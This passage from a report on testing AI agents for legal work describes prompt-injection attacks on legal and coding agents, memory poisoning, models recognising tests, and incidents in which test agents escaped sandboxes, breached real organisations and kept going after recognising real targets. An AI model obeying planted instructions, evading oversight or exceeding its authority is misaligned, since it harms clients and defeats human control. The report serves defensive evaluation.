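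Both attempts targeted courts, but an opposing firm's agent would have read the same text. Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* advises litigators to check filings and disclosed material for invisible text aimed at AI tools.

An injection can also be visible. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026) describes attacks that look like ordinary drafting, such as a clause about how automated reviewers must record a term. A lawyer skimming a long agreement could easily miss such a clause. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob work for Ivo, which sells contract-review software.

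The agent can't ignore every command in a document. Contracts consist largely of commands to the parties, and an associate may want the agent to follow a court's filing guide. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, would let an agent follow instructions from a document the user has chosen to trust, but only within the limits of that choice.

### A flaw in a legal research product

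Artificial Lawyer's *PromptArmor To Protect Lawyers From GenAI Vendor Security Risks* (April 2025) said "we don't know" whether legal products had such vulnerabilities. By the end of that year, the security company PromptArmor had found one in Vincent AI, vLex's research assistant.

PromptArmor's *Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)* describes an attack on vLex's Vincent. The researchers used white text to hide a fake witness quotation containing web page code in a document. When a user uploaded the document and asked Vincent to list the direct quotations, Vincent repeated the fake one. The user's browser then ran the code, which covered the screen with a copy of the vLex login page. Any password typed there would have gone to the attacker.

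The hidden text was formatted as a quotation, so Vincent had done what the user asked. A model trained to ignore commands from outsiders might therefore have made the same mistake. Stopping the browser from running code that appears in an answer is the more reliable fix.

PromptArmor sells a service that monitors AI vendors, so it has an interest in publicising such flaws. It did not find that the attack exposed one customer's data to another, and vLex fixed the flaw before publication.

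### Three abilities that are dangerous together

An injection does the most damage when an agent reads untrusted text, can access private data and can act on the outside world. Bhattarai and Vu call this combination the "lethal trifecta". Marlow Pike's agent has all three because it reads the supplier's documents, searches the manufacturer's file and sends email.

Removing any one of them blocks the theft in the example. The agent can't send the chronology unless it has access to the manufacturer's file and an outside connection. Outside connections include more than email. A search on an outside legal database sends the search terms to another company, and an agent that opens web pages can put confidential text in the address it requests.

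Bhattarai and Vu count writing to memory as an action too. An agent that can't send anything in one session may store an instruction and follow it in a later session where it has more tools.

### Instructions that wait in memory

The chance that an attack through memory succeeds is the product of two others:

P(attack succeeds) = P(instruction is stored) × P(agent follows it, once stored)

If an agent saves a document's hidden instruction to memory 5% of the time and follows saved instructions 80% of the time, the attack succeeds 4% of the time.

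In *Bad Memory* (July 2026), Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues measured the second factor in two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They built a workspace for a fictional software engineer, with files that hold the engineer's preferences and project rules. Each agent loads some of these files at the start of every session and opens others when they seem relevant.

The researchers put one of three malicious instructions in a file and then gave the agent an ordinary task. The instructions were to add code that prints the user's private login key, to install a software package with known security flaws, and to recommend a particular credit card. The table shows how often the agents complied in ten trials.

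| Model and agent | Expose the key | Install the package | Recommend the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Code | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, Codex | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The stronger models refused the plainly malicious instruction but usually installed the package, which looked like routine setup. GPT-5.2's result for the package was 0% only because it left the installation to the user. It still accepted the instruction and, in some runs, copied it into a more trusted file.

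Ten trials give only rough estimates. An attack that works a quarter of the time would fail ten times in a row in about 6% of experiments. Each instruction was also in a different file, so comparing the columns doesn't show which goal is easiest to achieve.

Gadgil and colleagues then ran three sessions in a row: the task, an unrelated request and a similar task. Opus 4.7 never exposed the key, but the instruction was still in the file at the end of all ten sequences. A weaker model that opened the same file later might obey it. Haiku 4.5 exposed the key in 60% of first sessions and 100% of later ones, because it had already written the code into one project file and then used that file as an example. A legal agent could similarly copy a planted clause from one contract into the next.

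The study gives less evidence on how instructions get into memory. In early attempts, the researchers could not easily make the agents overwrite their memory files with outside content. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) reports more success with an attack built for this purpose, which got a malicious rule into memory in 61.7% to 77.5% of cases on Claude Code and another agent, OpenClaw. Some of those tests ran Claude Code with a different company's model, which may explain part of the difference. The attack worked less well through PDFs and images than through other inputs, but it still got some rules into memory.

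False information stored by an agent can do as much harm as a stored command. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,896 cases, most of which planted something in one interaction and triggered it in a later one. Corrupting stored information was the most dangerous strategy overall. At Marlow Pike, this could be a false note of the supplier's bank details, which contains no command for a filter to detect. The researchers used simulated tools and excluded tasks that models could not complete even when asked directly, so the rates may be higher than in ordinary use.

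The user may not learn that a file influenced the agent's work. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura and Güler (2026) planted malicious guidance in coding agents' memory files. Claude Code mentioned the file in about two-thirds of its final messages. Another agent, OpenCode, mentioned it almost only in its reasoning, which a developer may never read. Some agents that identified the file as an attack still wrote insecure code.

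### Measuring attacks and useful work together

An agent that does nothing can't obey an attacker, so a low rate of successful attacks may only mean that the agent is useless. Researchers therefore report two figures:

Attack success rate = runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal ÷ runs with an attack

Utility = runs in which the agent completes the user's task ÷ all runs

These tests measure the agent's utility both with and without an attack. A single run can count as both a successful attack and a completed task, as when Marlow Pike's agent emails the chronology and then writes a good summary.

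AgentDojo, a test from 2024, made this approach standard. It gives an agent ordinary office, banking, travel and workplace chat tasks, and puts the attack in something a tool returns. The original version had 97 tasks and 629 attack cases, and a later one has 949 attack cases. Some models now resist its fixed attacks too easily, so newer versions adapt the attacks. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a version in which another model rewrites each attack up to six times.

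*Render Before Reading* (2026) shows why the second figure matters. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero, but in many of the runs the researchers inspected, it put off financial tasks because the request left out details. To test its resistance properly, the researchers had to tell it to act without asking for clarification.

Defences can reduce utility in the same way. The table combines results from *AutoDojo* (2026) and *CT0* (2026), which both used AgentDojo tasks. The utility figures come from runs without an attack.

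| Defence | Attack success, before and after | Utility, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, a filter (*AutoDojo*) | Under 10%, then 0% | 89.5%, then 54.4% |
| A fast guard model (*CT0*) | 16 of 64, then 4 | 23 of 32, then 13 |
| The agent's own model as guard (*CT0*) | 16 of 64, then 2 | 23 of 32, then 22 |

The PIGuard filter stopped every fixed attack, but the agent failed more than a third of the tasks it had previously completed. When *AutoDojo* adapted the attacks to the filter, 8.2% succeeded. In *CT0*, the agent's own model gave better protection, but the test was small, with 32 tasks and two fixed attacks.

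### How well current models resist

Developers now publish how often attacks succeed against new models. According to The Decoder, Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's rules. It failed on 3.77% of indirect attacks, which arrive in files, emails or tool results. Indirect attacks are the main concern for law firms. OpenAI has since described GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" in its safety overview.

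A law firm's chance of a breach depends not only on these percentages but also on how often people attack and what the agent can do. Results also vary with the software around the model. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, VentureBeat reports, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Opus 5 did much better, but Anthropic measured its browser result in Anthropic's own software, not in a legal vendor's.

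### Training and filtering

Training a model to resist injection adds no extra step for the lawyer, but it can damage other abilities. *SecOPD* (2026) examined 46 maths problems that a model had answered correctly before such training and got wrong afterwards. Only four of the wrong answers were reasoning errors. In 20, the model switched to an unrelated problem in its final answer. A lawyer would notice an answer about the wrong contract, but would still have to ask again.

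A filter can check the text for hidden instructions before the agent reads it. Heimann and colleagues tested 11 small filters on 683 private and 510 public contracts, all unaltered. The worst filter flagged 92.4% of the private contracts and all of the public ones. Another flagged none, but was no better than chance at telling an attacked contract from a clean one.

The filters wrongly flag contracts partly because contracts are long. Most of the filters read a contract in pieces of about 512 tokens and flag the whole document if any piece looks suspicious. The median contract had 13 pieces. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of pieces, independently of one another, it would flag about 12% of such contracts.

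The filters also recognised familiar wording better than meaning. Seven of the 11 gave an instruction a lower score when it was addressed to an AI system than to "you". A list of five search patterns caught two of the nine planted instructions and raised almost no false alarms. No filter both caught more instructions and raised fewer false alarms than this list.

Large language models did far better. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged none of the clean contracts. The cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 1.7% of the private clean contracts, but it flagged 80% of contracts containing a harmless instruction to AI reviewers, such as a request to include the contract's date in every summary. When Haiku screened every contract and Opus rechecked only the flagged passages, together they caught 90% of the planted instructions with no false alarms, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus alone.

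Ivo could benefit from these results. The study measured whether a screen spots an attack, but not whether a review agent would have followed the hidden instructions. The screening model also reads the hostile text, so an attacker can try to deceive it too. The researchers did not measure the delay that screening adds, which could matter to a lawyer waiting for an answer. They recommend that a flag alert a lawyer rather than block the review.

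Instructions hidden in invisible text are easier to handle than instructions in visible text. *Render Before Reading* studies a defence that gives the model a picture of each page, so white text on a white page should disappear, but an instruction in a visible clause would still reach the model.

### Separating instructions from data and limiting tools

Other defences assume that some attacks will deceive the model. A system called CaMeL works out the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, before the agent reads any untrusted text. A document can then supply a date or a name, but it cannot add a step, such as sending an email, to the plan. According to Qu and colleagues, CaMeL fully protects both the choice of actions and the flow of data, as long as the tools themselves are trustworthy.

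A fixed plan makes the agent less flexible, and the next step in legal research often depends on what was in the last document. If the supplier's motion mentions an earlier settlement, a good researcher looks for it, but the agent cannot unless its plan allowed for that search. Marlow Pike could let the agent ask the associate to approve a new step, but this would take the associate's time and bring back the risk of careless approval.

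The firm could also split the work between two models. One would read the disclosed documents without access to tools and return only set fields, such as dates and names. The other would use the tools without seeing the original text. This suits deadlines better than legal arguments, which don't fit into set fields, but a false date in a document would still reach the second model.

A simpler rule is to withdraw risky tools once the agent has read untrusted text. Under this rule, after opening the delivery schedule, Marlow Pike's agent could still search the Matter A file and save a draft, but it could not send email outside the firm, browse the web or write to memory. Almost every legal task involves someone else's documents, so the restriction would apply most of the time. The agent would mostly prepare work for a person to send, which many firms may prefer anyway.

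More precise requests also make these attacks less likely to succeed. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when users' requests were most open-ended and 13.9% when they fully specified the action. A request like "deal with the supplier's email" is therefore riskier than "save the attachment and tell me the hearing date".

None of these limits on tools prevents false information from misleading the agent. Heimann and colleagues also planted false statements that lawyers for both sides had already reviewed and approved the relevant terms. These statements contain no command, and the filters could not detect them, though the language models detected some. An agent that relied on such a statement could report that a contract contains no service guarantees without making a forbidden tool call.

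Qu and colleagues express the missing protection as a condition. If q is the user's question, d the document and δ added text that should not affect the correct answer, the agent's judgement J should stay the same:

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

The symbol ⊕ means that someone has inserted δ into d. No defence they reviewed guarantees this. Marlow Pike can test for it by adding an irrelevant boast or a false claim of prior approval to contracts its lawyers have already reviewed, and checking whether the agent's answers change.

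## What stress tests can and cannot show

Tests of citations, leaks and tool calls usually cover one kind of failure at a time. Marlow Pike's agent cites sources, handles client information and calls tools in a single task, so the firm also needs to test whole tasks under difficult conditions. One way is red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail.

### How a firm runs a combined test

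The law firm DLA Piper sells a service called legal red teaming. *Legal red teaming* (Blair, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) sets out the original method, and *Legal red teaming, one year in* (DLA Piper, 2025) adds lessons from client work. Both papers are labelled "Attorney Advertising". They explain the procedure well but give no failure rates, and the systems they describe include a shopping assistant and chatbots for patients and doctors but no legal agents.

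Lawyers list the areas of law a tool could breach, then write prompts to provoke each breach, asking the same question in different ways, as they would in a deposition. Some testers act as hackers or tricksters, like the visitor who got a car dealer's chatbot to offer a new car for $1. Others act as ordinary users. Blair and colleagues think ordinary users are much more likely than attackers to trigger a harmful answer.

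The lawyers score each answer from 1 (minimal risk) to 5 (critical risk). A language model writes thousands of variations on the prompts that worked, and another model, trained on the lawyers' scores, grades the answers. Lawyers check a sample of those grades. The developers then add safeguards against the worst answers, and the team can repeat the test.

Marlow Pike could adapt this method to the brief in Matter A, using a copy of its system with invented clients. The tester puts a false citation in the supplier's motion, a canary in the Matter B file and a hidden instruction in a delivery schedule. The address book contains both Danas. The tester then asks for the brief, the calendar entry and the email to the partner.

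The firm should decide before testing what counts as a failure and how serious each kind is. A settlement figure that leaks into another client's session might score 5, while a repeated search might score 1. If a run fails, the tester can remove the traps one at a time to find the cause. The firm can then fix the fault, withdraw the tool or require approval for the action. DLA Piper warns that many clients test just before launch, when changes cost most, and that heavy restrictions can limit a tool to stock answers.

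### Which conditions raise the failure rate

A stress test should specify its conditions, because "heavy use" could mean almost anything.

| Condition | Example at Marlow Pike |
|---|---|
| Long files | The date of service is on one page of a 3,000-page file |
| Simultaneous sessions | Forty lawyers use the agent at once, on both sides of the wall |
| Failed tools | The case-law search times out or returns half a judgment |
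| Deadlines | The associate says the brief is due in ten minutes |
| Conflicting instructions | The partner says not to file, but the court's guide says to submit |
| Repeated runs | The tester gives the agent the same task 20 times |

The best evidence covers failed tools and repeated runs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on general research tasks and airline customer service. They ran each task five times, reworded each request five ways and made tools fail at random 20% of the time. Most models handled the tool failures well. Rewording the requests did more harm, though the effect varied widely between models. Even the newest models often solved a task on one run and failed it on another.

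*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) also found that wording affects how often agents succeed. When requests were reworded and padded with irrelevant details and corrections, an agent using Gemini 2.0 Flash failed 19 of 160 runs, up from 5. Tool failures lowered the success rate by 7.5 to 10 percentage points, a larger effect than Rabanser and colleagues saw in most models. Gupta tested only 20 tasks and two older models, so Rabanser and colleagues' larger study is a better guide to current agents.

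Neither study tested long files, simultaneous sessions or deadlines. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one suggestive episode involving a deadline. During a test, an agent paused because it doubted that it should run unauthorised code on another company's system. A second agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. The approval and the deadline arrived together, so the episode cannot show which one mattered. Marlow Pike would have to measure these effects itself, changing one condition at a time.

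### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose the agent completes 300 independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but it could still be just under that, which would mean nearly 100 failures over 10,000 tasks.

For n clean runs, the highest rate p that remains plausible at 95% confidence satisfies:

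(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, p is roughly 3 ÷ n.

| Clean runs | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in 10,000 tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Showing that a leak happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks takes about 30,000 clean runs. A single failure raises the number of runs needed, to about 470 for a limit of 1%. It would be wrong to fix the fault and delete the failed run from the count, because the repaired agent is a different system and needs its own test.

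Serious failures can be too rare for a small test to detect. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, a model broke into a real organisation's systems. At that rate, about 1 in 23,500, a test of 300 runs would have a 1.3% chance of including at least one such case.

### Why similar prompts count for less

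These calculations assume that the runs are independent, but four of Anthropic's six runs came from the same test scenario. If a feature of a scenario causes a failure in one run, it will probably cause the same failure in other runs of that scenario.

Suppose Marlow Pike creates 300 prompts by wording ten situations in 30 ways each. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent runs these are worth:

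Effective runs = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of runs, m is the number of wordings per situation, and ρ measures how closely results within a situation agree. If ρ is 0, the 300 runs are independent. If ρ is 0.2, they give as much information as about 44 independent runs, and the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 6.6% even if the test finds no failures. If ρ is 1, every wording of a situation gives the same result, so the test gives as much information as ten independent runs and the limit rises to 26%.

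Repeated attempts at the same task can give very similar results. In the test by Li, Ko and colleagues, the result of GPT-6 Astra's first attempt predicted the results of the other 19 for about three-quarters of the tasks. Similarly, the 600 requests in EU-Agent-Bench came from only 60 originals.

Marlow Pike would usually learn more from testing a new situation, such as a different court or type of contract, than from rewording an old one. It still needs to repeat some tests to find the tasks on which the agent is inconsistent.

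### Attackers who adapt

A failure rate from a fixed set of attacks does little to predict how well a defence will hold up against someone who studies it and keeps trying. The PIGuard filter, for example, stopped every fixed attack but not every adapted one. Even without adapting, an attacker whose attempts each have an independent 1% chance of success has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

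Real attempts are not independent either. When Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through the screen, single attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one in ten would succeed 86% of the time, but the measured rate was only 78.6% even after 200 attempts. Repeated attacks evidently kept failing in some situations. Testers should therefore measure success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, because the first figure doesn't reliably predict the later ones.

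The testers should also know how the defence works and be free to change their attacks. An opponent probably can't query Marlow Pike's agent directly, but could buy the same product and practise on it. Limits enforced by ordinary software hold however an attack is worded, although that software can have flaws.

### Graders that make mistakes

Nobody at Marlow Pike could read 30,000 trajectories, so a test that large needs an LLM judge. Rabanser and colleagues list their reliance on one as a limitation. If a judge catches 80% of failures, 300 runs with no flagged failures provide as much evidence as 240 correctly graded ones, and the failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.25% rather than 1%.

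As with citation checkers, false alarms can far outnumber real failures when failures are rare. If an agent leaks in 1 of every 10,000 runs and a judge wrongly flags 1% of runs without a leak, 30,000 runs would produce about three real leaks and 300 false alarms.

Blair and colleagues have lawyers check a sample of the automated grades. This can reveal false alarms, but a random sample may contain no real failures, and then it can't show how many the judge misses. Marlow Pike could also insert known failures into the trajectories. If it inserted 50 and the judge caught them all, the judge could still be missing nearly 6% of similar failures, and perhaps more of the subtle kinds that nobody thought to insert. Ordinary software is better at checking exact facts, such as whether the calendar shows 14 June.

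The answer key can be wrong too. Rabanser and colleagues used several tests, including one in which an earlier study had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. When they removed those tasks, the agents' measured accuracy improved.

### Models that recognise a test

An agent may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent runs, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest.

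This measures what models can recognise when someone asks, not what they notice or act on unprompted. Their answers also depend on how the question is worded. When asked about the motive behind two sets of test tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered that it was to measure its performance, but it usually identified the same records as tests when asked where they came from.

Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal whether it has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six fairly small open models and found a signal that separated test prompts from ordinary ones. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to prompts from an honesty test gave no sign that the model had recognised a test. Larger models may differ.

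The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test refused more requests and got higher safety scores. That could be partly because an obviously dangerous request looks like a test and also deserves a refusal. Experiments that altered the internal signal of this recognition are stronger evidence, and they changed how often models complied with harmful requests. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues that found little change in behaviour when reasoning models said they were being tested.

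According to Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model so often mentioned being tested. For Marlow Pike, the practical response is to make test files look like ordinary ones. A folder of perfectly tidy documents with one oddly precise settlement figure could reveal to a model that it is being tested.

### Invented files and real ones

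Tests that use invented files can also mislead because these files are simpler than real ones. A real client file contains duplicate drafts, poor scans and emails about unrelated matters, all of which can cause search errors.

OpenAI has addressed both problems by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed this use of their data. They removed the old model's last reply and had a new model write another. They then used the new replies to estimate how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release.

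GPT-5.2 rarely recognised the replayed conversations as tests. It labelled 5.1% of them that way, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all the examples from traditional tests, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The replays were used to forecast how common misbehaviour would be, and the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the forecasts got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for a test made of difficult prompts.

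Some forecasts were far off. Williams and colleagues expected GPT-5.4 to use its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast, mostly because the simulated tools did not behave like the real ones. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming nothing would change from the previous model. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

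The main study excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files, so it left out most legal work. Marlow Pike could run its own version by replaying closed matters with a simulated mail server and calendar. The test copies would need the same ethical walls as the originals, and the firm should check whether its duties to former clients allow this use. It should also avoid cases with published judgments, since the model's training data may include the outcome.

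### Products that outsiders cannot fully test

A firm that buys its agent may not be able to run such a replay, because the replay requires a separate copy of the product and the full trajectories, and a vendor may offer neither. The Stanford researchers faced the same limit when they tested legal research tools.

Independent testers also have less access to representative conversations than developers do, as OpenAI acknowledges. When OpenAI replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, its forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for its own recent data. OpenAI also warns that conversations people chose to share may not represent sensitive uses, and legal work is one such use.

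Marlow Pike has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. It can ask for a test copy, complete logs and permission to share results with other firms. If the vendor refuses to provide logs, the firm can still check the product's outputs and any changes to its own records, but it would miss leaks that stay inside the product.

### Results that go out of date

A test result applies to the version tested. DLA Piper says technical teams often assured it that a change had not affected a tool's safeguards, but testing showed that it had. For example, replacing the model that writes summaries could weaken a content filter elsewhere in the system. The firm gives no figures and earns money from repeat tests, but the Princeton study of court filings also found differences between versions, with GPT-5.1 inventing citations more often than the best release of GPT-4o.

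Marlow Pike should repeat a fixed set of cases whenever the vendor changes the model, the search system or the instructions. A small set will catch only large changes. The firm would need about 2,300 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%. It could instead ask the vendor to keep the tested version in place until the new one has passed, although that might delay security fixes.

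### Test agents that reached real systems

Making a test more realistic can make it dangerous. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models in one of its hacking tests had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, while looking for the answers to the test.

OpenAI gave a fuller account in August. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the agents could download software through an internal service. They exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet and also used it to leave messages for one another. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had solved, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Most of the agents already had the answer but continued because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it.

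The models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI gives its customers. In later tests, adding the software and instructions used in ChatGPT reduced attacks on infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. A test of an unprotected model can therefore greatly overstate how often the finished product will misbehave. This is another reason for Marlow Pike to test the product it will use.

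On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed the six runs from its own review, which involved three models. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It eventually recognised that the company was real but continued.

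Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. It had considered that it might be on the real internet but decided that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. The third model, an internal research version, stopped after concluding that its target was real. These models did harm because they mistook the real world for a test, which is the opposite problem from an agent behaving well because it recognises a test.

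Martin (2026), in *When AI agents go rogue and breach security*, draws lessons for law firms from both disclosures. He argues that the models followed their instructions, like a new associate told that every file is a training exercise. This explanation fits much of Anthropic's account but not OpenAI's, in which agents bypassed controls and some noted that they were probably acting without authority. Martin heads LawDroid, which sells legal AI products, but his main advice is sound. He says a firm should limit what an agent can reach and not rely on instructions alone.

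Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. It now asks outside testers of models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to check that the test environment is isolated before each test, confirm that the task is solvable and monitor the run as it happens. Testers should also write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that the model has no access may be false.

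Marlow Pike's test is much safer than a hacking exercise, but an email to an invented supplier could still reach a real company with the same name. The firm should use a mail server that cannot deliver outside the test. It should also accept a report from the agent that it cannot finish, especially when the tester has deliberately broken a tool.

### Monitoring the agent in use

Once lawyers start using the agent, the firm can collect evidence from the current version's work on real files. Williams and colleagues check their forecasts by grading conversations the same way before and after release. Marlow Pike could likewise apply the definitions of failure from its tests to live work.

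A random sample of real trajectories would be especially useful because the firm would not have to assume that its test prompts resembled real tasks. If lawyers read 300 randomly chosen trajectories from the past year and found no failures, the firm could put the year's failure rate below about 1%. The reading would take 75 hours at 15 minutes per trajectory, and the lawyers could still miss advice that a confidential figure had influenced.

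Automated monitoring can search all the runs for rarer events, such as a file opened from the wrong matter, but only if someone switches it on and acts on what it finds. OpenAI had not run its reasoning monitors on the hacking test, but later found that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A team had noticed some of the agents' messages in late May, but the people who handled the first security incident in July did not know what the messages meant.

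The organisations affected by an agent may not notice either. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April, and the two organisations it had reached by 30 July had not detected the intrusions. After the incidents, Anthropic built a monitor that can block an action before the tool runs, end the task and alert a person. Marlow Pike would need the same kind of monitor for outgoing email, because a report the next morning would come too late to stop a message.

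Martin advises firms to decide in advance who declares an incident, when they must notify clients, whether their insurance covers it and how long they keep the agent's records. They also have to decide what the monitor may read. A monitor that keeps notes from both Matter A and Matter B could carry information across the wall between them, so each matter needs its own monitor, with alerts going to the general counsel.
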